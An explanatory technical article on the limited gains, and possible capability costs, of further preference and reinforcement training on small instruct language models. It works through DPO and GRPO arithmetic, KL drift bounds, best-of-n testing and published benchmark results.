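# Why instruction-tuned small language models gain little from further alignment training, and what that training can cost them

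## What an instruct checkpoint is, and what further alignment training tries to add

Small language models are text-generating neural networks with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many companies and research groups publish these parameters ("open weights"), so anyone can download a small model, run it on a single graphics card and train it further. Most people download an instruct checkpoint, which is the released weights of a model that its maker has already trained to follow instructions and to answer in ways people prefer.

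Further alignment training is any additional training of an instruct checkpoint that aims to make its answers more helpful, honest, safe or preferred. A team might want a model that refuses fewer harmless questions, or one that stops inventing citations. Alignment scores often rise by only a few points or not at all, while scores for reasoning, knowledge or format-following sometimes fall. Some teams get large gains, and some of those teams see no measurable drop in other scores. The outcome depends heavily on how much alignment training the model's developer had already done.

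### From raw text to an assistant

The maker first pretrains the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which is about fifty times larger than any model in the small range. The model has learned the fact it is asked for, but not the habit of giving it and stopping. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

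Everything after pretraining goes by the name post-training, and Lambert sorts it into three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. A training example might pair the request "Name three rivers in France" with a list of three rivers, and the model learns to predict each token of the list from the text before it. According to Lambert, SFT mostly teaches format and provides the basis for instruction-following.

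Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of single good answers. Lambert describes it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforces the attempts that pass.

Makers of small models can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can imitate the teacher's finished answers, or it can write its own answers and learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Training data is called on-policy if it is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from people or other models.

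### Two published recipes

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of how one small model was trained. The company pretrained a 3-billion-parameter network on 11.2 trillion tokens. It mixed instruction and reasoning datasets into the last stretch of pretraining, so even the "base" model had seen some of the kind of data used in post-training. It then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to handle long inputs, and on 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning (four passes over 35 billion). SFT started only after these stages, with four passes over 1.8 billion tokens from 22 datasets.

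The team then did preference training with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO (described below). According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a longer account of the same project, that run used 169,000 comparisons. Some of the data came from the public Tulu 3 preference collection. No such data existed for answers with written-out reasoning, so the team generated its own, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write the better answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one to write the worse. Finally, the team averaged the weights of several checkpoints, which restored performance on long inputs.

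Anyone who runs DPO on SmolLM3 is therefore repeating the preference stage. If they use the Tulu 3 collection, they are also reusing data that helped train the checkpoint.

Alibaba's Qwen models took another route. As the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sets out, the largest Qwen3 models went through four stages:

1. a short round of SFT on worked reasoning;
2. reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers;
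3. more SFT, to combine answers that show reasoning with answers that do not;
4. a broad round of reinforcement learning over more than 20 kinds of task, with some of the rewards coming from a model trained on human preferences.

The small models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, skipped these four stages. They first learned to imitate teacher answers, then generated their own and adjusted their token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. The Qwen team found that this took a tenth of the computing time of the four stages and gave better scores. A small Qwen3 model may never have trained directly on a preference comparison, but it learned to match the token probabilities of teachers that had been through preference training, so for practical purposes it is still aligned.

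Newer instruct checkpoints are more capable before any further training, but their developers often disclose less about how they trained them. In March 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the 9- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 as the most intelligent models under 15 billion parameters that handle both text and images. Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version mentions large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't give the training recipe. Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen4, but TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covers an open model with 35 billion parameters, well above the small range.

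The term "instruct checkpoint" thus covers models with quite different training histories, and even the order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of models before and after post-training, includes several whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. Most developers publish only the final model, but releases like these let outsiders measure what each stage added.

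### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the prompt "Can I take ibuprofen on an empty stomach?", the chosen answer might explain the risk to the stomach and when to ask a pharmacist, and the rejected answer might be only "Yes".

People used to label such pairs by hand, which is slow and expensive. Hugging Face describes two cheaper methods. The "strong vs. weak" method takes one answer from a good model and one from a poor model, and assumes the good model's answer is better. The on-policy method samples several answers from the model being trained, then uses a checking program or a scoring model to choose a better and a worse one. On-policy pairs stay close to what the model would write, but they are only as good as the grader.

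The older way to use preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs a separate reward model that predicts which answers people like, and then a reinforcement learning loop that optimizes against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both. As Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains, it trains directly on the pairs, favouring the chosen answers while limiting the change from a fixed reference model. For a prompt x with chosen answer c and rejected answer r, the loss is:

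loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ] )

Here π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the chosen answer. π₀(c|x) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting, often 0.1. The quantity in square brackets is the reward margin: how much training has widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference model. (Training software often reports it already multiplied by β.)

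For example, suppose the starting checkpoint assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42. The reference margin is the difference, 2, so the chosen answer is already about seven times as probable before training. At the first step the trained and reference models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the chosen answer to −38 and lowers the rejected one to −50, the reward margin is 2 + 8 = 10, and with β at 0.1 the loss drops to 0.31.

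The starting loss is 0.69 for every pair, whatever the reference margin, so DPO initially gives equal weight to pairs the checkpoint already ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the chosen answer had fallen to −45 and the rejected one to −57, the reward margin would again be 10 and the loss again 0.31, although both answers had become less likely. The lost probability would move to other answers, and neither the pair nor the loss specifies which ones.

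A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller shift is enough to lower the loss. *The Smol Training Playbook* states the opposite, that low values keep the model close, but its results fit the standard reading better. The team tried values from 0.01 to 0.99 and found that 0.1 worked best. Lower values left the model worse than the SFT checkpoint it started from, as one would expect if a low β let it move far from the reference.

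### KL divergence, GRPO and LoRA

How far a model has wandered is its drift, and the usual measure is KL divergence, which compares one model's distribution over answers with another's:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over answers y of π(y|x) × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. If the starting checkpoint answers a yes-or-no question "yes" half the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Identical models score zero. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, so a drift figure means little unless its author states the direction. Long answers have too many possibilities to sum over, so researchers sample answers from one model and average the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

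Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method that the Qwen team used for the checkable problems in Qwen3. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, scores them, and reinforces those that beat the group's average:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If the model attempts a maths problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct attempt more probable and the others less so. If all four attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so a strong starting model learns less from the same set of problems. The Qwen team selected problems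 that were as hard as possible but still learnable, and in 170 training steps their flagship model's score on a 2024 competition mathematics exam rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves memory during training and works with any of these losses. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Qwen3.5-4B's hidden layers are 2,560 wide, and a square weight matrix of that width holds about 6.6 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two matrices, one 2,560 by 16 and the other 16 by 2,560, which together hold about 82,000 trainable numbers, or 1.25% as many. Model makers now plan for this use. Qwen released a Qwen3.5 base model for fine-tuning and research, "not direct interaction", but had already trained the special markers that open and close a chat turn so that LoRA users could adopt the official chat format efficiently.

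### What the common benchmarks test

Experiments on small models repeatedly use six tests. The first three in the table are used to measure alignment, and the last three to check general capability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations on writing, reasoning, coding and other topics | A strong language model grades each answer from 1 to 10 |
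| AlpacaEval 2 | Single open-ended requests | A language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo; the score is a win rate, often with a correction for length |
| IFEval | Explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas | A program checks each constraint |
| MMLU | Exam-style knowledge in 57 subjects | Multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives 25% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems that take several steps | The final number is right or wrong |
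| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday situations | The model must pick the most plausible of four continuations |

Alignment and capability scores can change independently. Türkoğlu cites Zheng and colleagues, who raised a model's MT-Bench score by training it on selected conversations, while its MMLU score barely changed.

### Headroom, gain and tax

Three differences between scores describe what further alignment training does to a checkpoint:

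headroom = best alignment score reachable with the given training signal − starting alignment score

alignment gain = alignment score after further training − starting alignment score

alignment tax = starting capability score − capability score after further training

Headroom depends on the training signal. If the preference labels come from a mediocre judge, the best reachable score may be far below the top of the scale, so a checkpoint at 70 out of 100 may have 5 points of headroom rather than 30. The tax can be negative if training improves capability.

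Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were already using "alignment tax" for lost capability scores in December 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published a well-known early measurement a few months later, in 2022. They made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, a base model, on example answers and then on human preferences. As Türkoğlu recounts, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but the preference training lowered scores on several public language tests. Mixing some pretraining updates into the preference stage reduced the losses, but some remained, including in translation. Researchers at Anthropic reported the same year that the tax affected small models but not large ones. InstructGPT also gained a lot from its training, since it started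 from a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. A team that starts from an instruct checkpoint could see similar losses for a far smaller gain.

Alignment gain and the alignment tax, meaning lost capability, have to be considered together, which the Pareto frontier makes possible. A trained model is on the frontier if no other model gives more alignment gain without more capability loss. Suppose one training run gains 2 points of alignment and loses 1 point of capability, a second gains 4 and loses 3, and a third gains 3 and loses 4. The third is off the frontier because the second gains more and loses less. The choice between the first two depends on what the user needs.

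How much an alignment method appears to help can depend heavily on the model's starting point. For example, if training on some preference data would bring a 3-billion-parameter model to 70 on an alignment scale, the gain would be 50 points for a base model that starts at 20, but only 4 points for an instruct checkpoint that starts at 66. The method, the data and the final model may be equally good in both cases.

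The stage-by-stage scores that Hugging Face reproduces for Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a small Microsoft model, show the same effect. They measure reasoning rather than alignment, but the arithmetic is the same. On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the model started at 71.8 and reached 82.9 and then 89.3 after two rounds of distillation, 93.6 after DPO, and 94.6 after reinforcement learning. DPO added 4.3 points to the checkpoint just before it. Comparing the DPO model with the original Phi-4-Mini would give a gain of 21.8 points, most of which came from distillation. Reinforcement learning added only 1 point on MATH-500 but 7.5 on a harder exam, where the score had been 50, so a small gain on one test can mean that the model was already close to the maximum score.

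The newest small models already score close to the maximum on IFEval. In the SmolLM3 project, preference training raised IFEval by 15 to 20 points over the SFT checkpoint. Qwen3.5-4B scores 89.8 as released, so the same recipe could add at most 10.2 points. The model has more room to improve on two harder tests of instruction-following, with scores of 59.2 on IFBench and 49.0 on MultiChallenge on the same model card. Further training can raise these scores only if its data contain something the maker's own data lacked.

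## Why the possible gain shrinks as the starting model improves

The gain from further alignment training usually shrinks well before a checkpoint reaches the top of the scale, because this training mostly moves probability between answers the checkpoint already gives. If nearly all of those answers are about equally good, moving probability between them changes little. A small model can also gain little because it almost never gives the good answer, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

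### The best model for a given reward and penalty

Suppose a grader gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y). If training maximized the average reward and nothing else, the best model would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if that answer scored well only because the grader made a mistake. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and look for the model π that maximizes

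average reward under π − β × KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π₀ is the starting checkpoint and β is the price of drift, in units of reward per nat. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A short proof follows the approach of Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting that back into the objective turns it into

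β log Z(x) − β × KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the only maximum is at π = π*.

The best model takes the checkpoint's own probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, and two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds. A smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that varying β across its possible values gives the highest reward available at each level of drift.

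DPO has the same target. For two answers to the same prompt, the log Z terms cancel, so the difference between their rewards is β times the reward margin from the DPO loss. Dymetman notes that DPO is built on this identity. The limits below therefore apply to DPO too, even though it skips the separate reward model.

### Why a spread of rewards matters

How much does the average reward rise when training has only just begun to pull the model away from the checkpoint? Write λ for 1/β, the strength of the pull, so that λ = 0 leaves the checkpoint unchanged. The slope of log Z with respect to λ is the average reward under the reweighted model. Differentiating once more gives the variance of the reward, meaning the average squared distance of the answers' rewards from their mean. For a weak pull, then:

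gain ≈ (variance of the reward under π₀) / β

The matching drift, which *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) also derives, is about half the variance divided by β².

For example, if a checkpoint's answers to a prompt score 4 or 8 out of 10 with equal chance, the mean is 6 and the variance is 4. If a better checkpoint's answers score 7 or 8 with equal chance, the mean is 7.5 and the variance is 0.25. The same weak pull raises the first checkpoint's mean score sixteen times as much as the second's, although both have the same best score and neither is near the top of the scale.

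The possible gain depends only on the spread in scores among answers to the same prompt. A checkpoint that always scores 9 on easy prompts and 3 on hard ones has a large spread across the test, but reweighting its answers gains nothing.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested how far this carries over to real training. They proved that when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a language model is likely to produce, reinforcement learning is very slow, however accurately the reward model ranks those answers. The time needed for a fixed gain grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance in scores. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, after SFT, using several reward models scaled to the same range. One ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. True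 reward rose much more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only about two thirds of pairs correctly but had variances of around 0.6. Across all the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers.

That experiment had only a handful of reward models, and the team built one of them to have low variance, so the exact correlations mean little. Low variance also limits the speed of training rather than its final result. Razin and colleagues found that the less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and could eventually make the true reward fall. The finding still applies directly to instruct checkpoints, because the same reward model can separate one model's answers well and another's hardly at all. A reward model that was useful for training a rough SFT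 model may give nearly every answer from a polished checkpoint the same high score.

### A worked example with two outcomes

The formulas become simple if every answer is either good, with reward 1, or bad, with reward 0. Let p be the chance that the checkpoint gives a good answer. The variance of the reward is then p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

Now choose β so that exp(1/β) = 3, which makes β about 0.91. The best model triples the weight of every good answer and leaves the bad ones alone, so after rescaling

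new chance of a good answer = 3p / (3p + 1 − p)

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain | Drift (KL, nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 0.064 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.02 |

The reward and the penalty for drift are the same in all three rows, and training is perfect in each. The checkpoint that starts in the middle gains about four times as much as the one that starts at 0.90 and more than six times as much as the one that starts at 0.02.

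The two small gains have different causes, which become clear when the penalty on drift is lowered. At β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, training multiplies the weight of a good answer by about 22,000. The checkpoint that started at 0.90 becomes almost perfect, but it gains only 0.10 because it had no more room to improve. The checkpoint that started at 0.02 had far more room and reaches 0.998, but this takes 3.9 nats of drift, about 160 times as much as in the table. In general, raising the probability of a good answer from p to 1 takes log(1/p) nats of drift, which is 0.11 nats from 0.90 and 3.9 nats from 0.02.

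This calculation also assumes that the good answer is already available for training. Reinforcement learning has to find it by sampling, which takes 50 attempts on average at p = 0.02. At p = 0.0001 it takes 10,000, and few training runs sample that many answers to one prompt. The starting model must place enough probability on high-reward answers, a requirement that theorists call coverage and that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states formally.

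So a checkpoint can gain little because it is already good, or because it almost never produces the good answer. The second reason usually limits small models on difficult tasks, such as long mathematical problems. The first is more common for tone, politeness and simple format rules, which the maker has already trained heavily. More reward optimization can do little for a model at 0.90, but a model at 0.02 may learn a lot from being shown good answers.

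An average score doesn't show which limit applies. Suppose two checkpoints both score 70%. One gives a good answer 70% of the time on every prompt, and tripling the weight of good answers raises its score to 87.5%. The other always succeeds on 70% of the prompts and always fails on the rest, so it gains nothing at any β, because all its answers to a given prompt earn the same reward.

### Every gain has a minimum drift

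The table suggests that gain and drift go together, and for rewards between 0 and 1 there is a firm rule. To raise the average reward by Δ, training must move at least Δ of probability from worse answers to better ones, since even a move from the worst possible answer to the best gains only 1 per unit of probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the probability that can move at a given KL divergence to √(KL/2). Together these give

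KL ≥ 2Δ²

A 5-point gain on a 100-point scale therefore needs at least 0.005 nats of drift, a 20-point gain at least 0.08, and a 50-point gain at least 0.5. These drift figures are averages per answer over the prompts in question. In experiments, models that drift further tend to forget more, so large gains carry a risk that small ones can avoid.

The rule gives a minimum, and the drift actually needed for a given gain depends on the starting point. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 takes 0.131 nats, close to the minimum of 0.125. Going from 0.90 to 0.964 takes 0.030 nats, against a minimum of 0.008. A checkpoint at 0.50 could gain the same 6.4 points with about 0.008 nats, so the better checkpoint needs between three and four times as much drift per point. These figures assume perfect training, and a real run can drift much further for the same gain or for none.

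Reward models usually produce scores with no upper or lower limit, to which Pinsker's inequality doesn't apply directly. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the rule to such scores. If very high and very low scores are about as rare under the starting model as they would be in a bell curve (or rarer), then

gain ≤ √( 2 × σ² × KL )

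where σ² measures the spread of the starting model's scores. A better training algorithm cannot beat this ceiling. The way round it is a starting model that gives exceptionally good answers more often than a bell curve would predict, because the limit then grows faster with drift. That is again a property of the checkpoint rather than of the method.

The amount of preference data sets another ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a joint law for the achievable gain:

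gain ≈ constant × σ × √( the smaller of log M and K )

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the drift the trainer allows. The law was tested on answers from an instruct checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which gave 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs in place of human judges, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on those labels. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

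Because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, extra data raises it slowly. Where data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Allowing more drift than the data supports does not help either, because the model then starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In the theory, a comparison also helps only with prompts for which its answers are relevant, so a large general-purpose collection may hold few useful comparisons for any one purpose. If further training improves a well-aligned checkpoint only slightly, using ten times as many pairs of the same kind is unlikely to change that.

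### When every sampled answer gets the same score

GRPO turns the shortage of variance into something a team can count, because a group whose answers all score alike contributes nothing. With right-or-wrong rewards and g samples per prompt, the chance of such a group is

p^g + (1 − p)^g

The first term is the chance that every answer is right, and the second the chance that every answer is wrong.

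| Chance of a correct answer | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

With 8 samples per group, a model that succeeds half the time wastes almost no groups, but one that succeeds 90% of the time wastes 43% of them, and one that succeeds 2% of the time wastes 85%. Aphale and Liu (2026) calculated in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that, with 8 samples, most groups are wasted when p is below 0.083. Since the formula is symmetrical, the same happens above 0.917. Larger groups help, but doubling the number of samples only about halves the lower threshold. They also showed that the average variance of the rewards within a group is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, which is the p(1 − p) from the two-outcome example, slightly reduced because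 the group is finite.

These figures assume that every prompt has the same p. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which raises the share of wasted groups above what the average p would suggest. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a run on the MATH dataset with 8 samples per problem, the rewards did not vary at all in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it, so the model was losing its training signal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss and accuracy can look stable while the updates have no effect, and that this happens with both all-right and all-wrong groups.

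All-wrong groups seem more worrying than all-correct ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two GRPO variants and found a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. Part of this correlation is expected because a weaker model fails more often whatever the cause, so it doesn't show that all-wrong groups held the model back.

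GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation softens the effect of low variance by enlarging the differences between rewards when p is near 0 or 1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzed a version of GRPO that has the exact value of p. In this version, the division acts like a smaller penalty on drift. With β as in the worked example, one complete round of this ideal training raises p from 0.90 to 0.997, or from 0.02 to 0.98 with 3.7 nats of drift. A real run has to estimate p from a handful of samples, and when p is 0.02, most groups contain no successes and therefore no differences to enlarge.

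A success in such a group gets a very large weight. A single correct answer among eight has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a model may reach a rare correct answer by luck, through faulty reasoning, and that GRPO then strongly reinforces that reasoning.

Another option is to stop comparing answers with their group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, so that every group produces an update. The total loss of signal therefore comes from GRPO's use of the group average, and a different formula can avoid it. But the new formula does not create headroom, since at p = 0.99 there is still only one percentage point to gain. At p = 0.02, the update discourages eight wrong answers without identifying a right one. In the two-outcome model, a small push on the log-odds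 still changes p only in proportion to p(1 − p).

### How earlier training can use up the variety

A higher starting score can even predict a worse result after further training, if the earlier training raised the score by making the model's answers more alike. Aphale and Liu trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-parameter code model, with between 1 and 5.8 passes of SFT over the same 5,000 problems, then ran identical GRPO training from each version. Before GRPO, more SFT raised the share of single attempts that were correct from 15.1% to 18.7%. But the best score during GRPO, measured as the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, fell from 0.81 for the lightest SFT to 0.48 for the heaviest.

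They think long SFT left the model with little variety in its answers. In one run from the heaviest SFT version, the single-attempt success rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200, where the formula gives 85% wasted groups. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek code model, which started with success rates of 35% to 41%, showed no such reversal, and all four of its versions improved slightly.

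This evidence is only suggestive. Both were base models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and the formula explains why a run stays stuck at 2% better than it explains why the run fell there. In a fuller evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, GRPO lowered the ten-attempt score of all five Qwen versions by 0.02 to 0.15, so even the best starting point did not really gain. The useful kind of variety is between good and bad answers. Adding randomness alone did not help, and when the team forced more of it into the heaviest SFT version, GRPO did even worse. Someone choosing between instruct checkpoints should therefore look at several sampled answers per prompt as well as the headline score.

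### Best-of-n sampling as a test before training

Sampling several answers also gives an estimate of how much further training could help, and it takes little compute. In best-of-n sampling, the checkpoint writes n answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without changing any weights. If the best of 16 answers is hardly better than a single answer, the reward has little improvement to select for.

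A team could take a few hundred prompts from the intended use, sample 16 answers to each, and compare the average reward of a single answer with that of the best of 4 and the best of 16. If single answers average 0.82 and the best of 16 averages 0.85, the possible gain with this grader is probably about 0.03. If the averages are 0.40 and 0.75, the samples include much better answers that training can reinforce. If they are 0.05 and 0.08, the checkpoint rarely produces anything good. In the two-outcome model, where a single answer is good with probability p, the best of n is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 16 samples, this is nearly 1 at p = 0.50 but only 0.28 at p = 0.02.

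Best-of-n sampling also has a known drift. Rank the checkpoint's possible answers by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall at any rank u, while the best of n falls there with density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence between those two distributions is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats for 4 samples and 1.84 for 16. Many researchers used this as the exact drift, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a checkpoint has just two possible answers, equally likely, the true drift can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is close to exact when the checkpoint is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with most long replies.

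A team that knows the drift, measured as KL divergence, can compare the gain and drift of best-of-n sampling with those of a training run. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n sampling gained at least as much reward for its drift as reinforcement learning did. If a training run drifts by several nats and still ends with less reward than best-of-4, most of that drift was probably wasted.

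The gain should be measured in average reward, because win rates can mislead here. When a single answer is compared with the best of n others from the same checkpoint, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. If there are no ties, the best-of-n answer therefore wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4, even if the scores differ by only a thousandth of a point.

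An imperfect grader is a more serious problem. Suppose all 16 answers are equally good, but the grader's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will then exceed the average by about 0.09, so a checkpoint with no room to improve will seem to have about nine points of headroom. The remedy is to pick the winners with one grader and score them again with an independent one, ideally a person. Mroueh's 2024 analysis shows that if the grader's error never exceeds ε, the measured gain of best-of-16 is off by at most about 1.6ε. With ε at 0.05, that is 8 points, as much as many teams hope to gain from an instruct checkpoint.

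The test can also underestimate the possible gain from training. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it improves, so an answer that appears in 2% of samples at first can become more common each round. The trained model can then surpass the best-of-16 result, though with more drift. Training on one prompt can also improve answers to others, whereas best-of-n treats each prompt separately.

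The main limit of best-of-n is that it uses only the checkpoint's own answers, so it cannot measure what the checkpoint might learn from other sources. SFT on worked solutions from people or a stronger model doesn't require the small model to find a solution first, and gains from a stronger teacher can be large. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning added nothing on tasks the model had already learned in pretraining, such as HellaSwag, but it brought large gains on tasks where pretraining had brought no visible progress, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, later checkpoints ended up better even though their scores before fine-tuning were no higher, so the model had apparently learned something relevant that did not yet show in its answers. The two results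 aren't fully comparable, because the sentence task had its own training examples while HellaSwag was only a test after general instruction training. Still, a low and flat best-of-n result is a reason to look for better example answers before giving up on the checkpoint.

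## What experiments on small instruct models have gained

Further training on a general collection of preference pairs usually barely changes a small instruct checkpoint's chat scores. Some experiments report gains of ten or twenty points, but in those cases the researchers trained directly on the skill they tested, used example answers much better than the checkpoint's own, or started from a checkpoint that had not yet had any preference training.

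### General preference data barely moves chat scores

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three instruct checkpoints with each of six algorithms. All 18 runs used LoRA and versions of UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023 in which a language model scored several other models' answers to the same prompts.

The algorithms included DPO and GRPO. PPO is an older kind of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of on pairs. SimPO is a version of DPO without the frozen reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and trains the model toward a minimum gap between them. ORPO also has no reference model and adds a preference term to ordinary SFT on the chosen answers.

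GPT-5.4-mini then graded every model from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench. The table gives each checkpoint's starting score and the change after training.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | −0.14 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| SimPO | −0.25 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| KTO | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| PPO | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
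| GRPO | −0.15 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| ORPO | −0.14 | −4.21 | −1.94 |

ORPO sharply lowered two MT-Bench scores, Llama's to 2.12 and Qwen's to 5.41. Of the other 16 runs, six raised the score, nine lowered it and one left it unchanged, with an average change of −0.03. Even the largest gain, +0.29 for SimPO on Llama, could easily be due to chance, because MT-Bench has only ten questions in each of its eight categories. The category scores moved much more than the totals. PPO, for instance, raised SmolLM3's reasoning score by a full point and lowered its coding score by the same amount.

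The training did change the models internally. Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected answers using a model's internal activations. KTO made the two kinds of answer easier to separate, while DPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen. Yet DPO slightly raised Llama's MT-Bench score and KTO slightly lowered it, so the internal changes did not reliably predict answer quality.

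Leaving out ORPO, SmolLM3's score fell by an average of 0.12, a worse result than for the other two models, even though it started lowest (4.84 out of 10) and so had the most room to improve. Training on UltraFeedback could not have closed most of that gap. SmolLM3's makers had already run their own preference stage, and UltraFeedback's answers come from models from 2023 or earlier.

A much smaller checkpoint gave similar results. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with eight preference losses. It used the first version of AlpacaEval, where the opponent is an older and weaker OpenAI model than in AlpacaEval 2. The checkpoint won 32.9% of comparisons before this training and between 31.1% and 36.0% after it, depending on the loss, for an average gain of one percentage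 point. Each win rate has an uncertainty of about 1.7 points.

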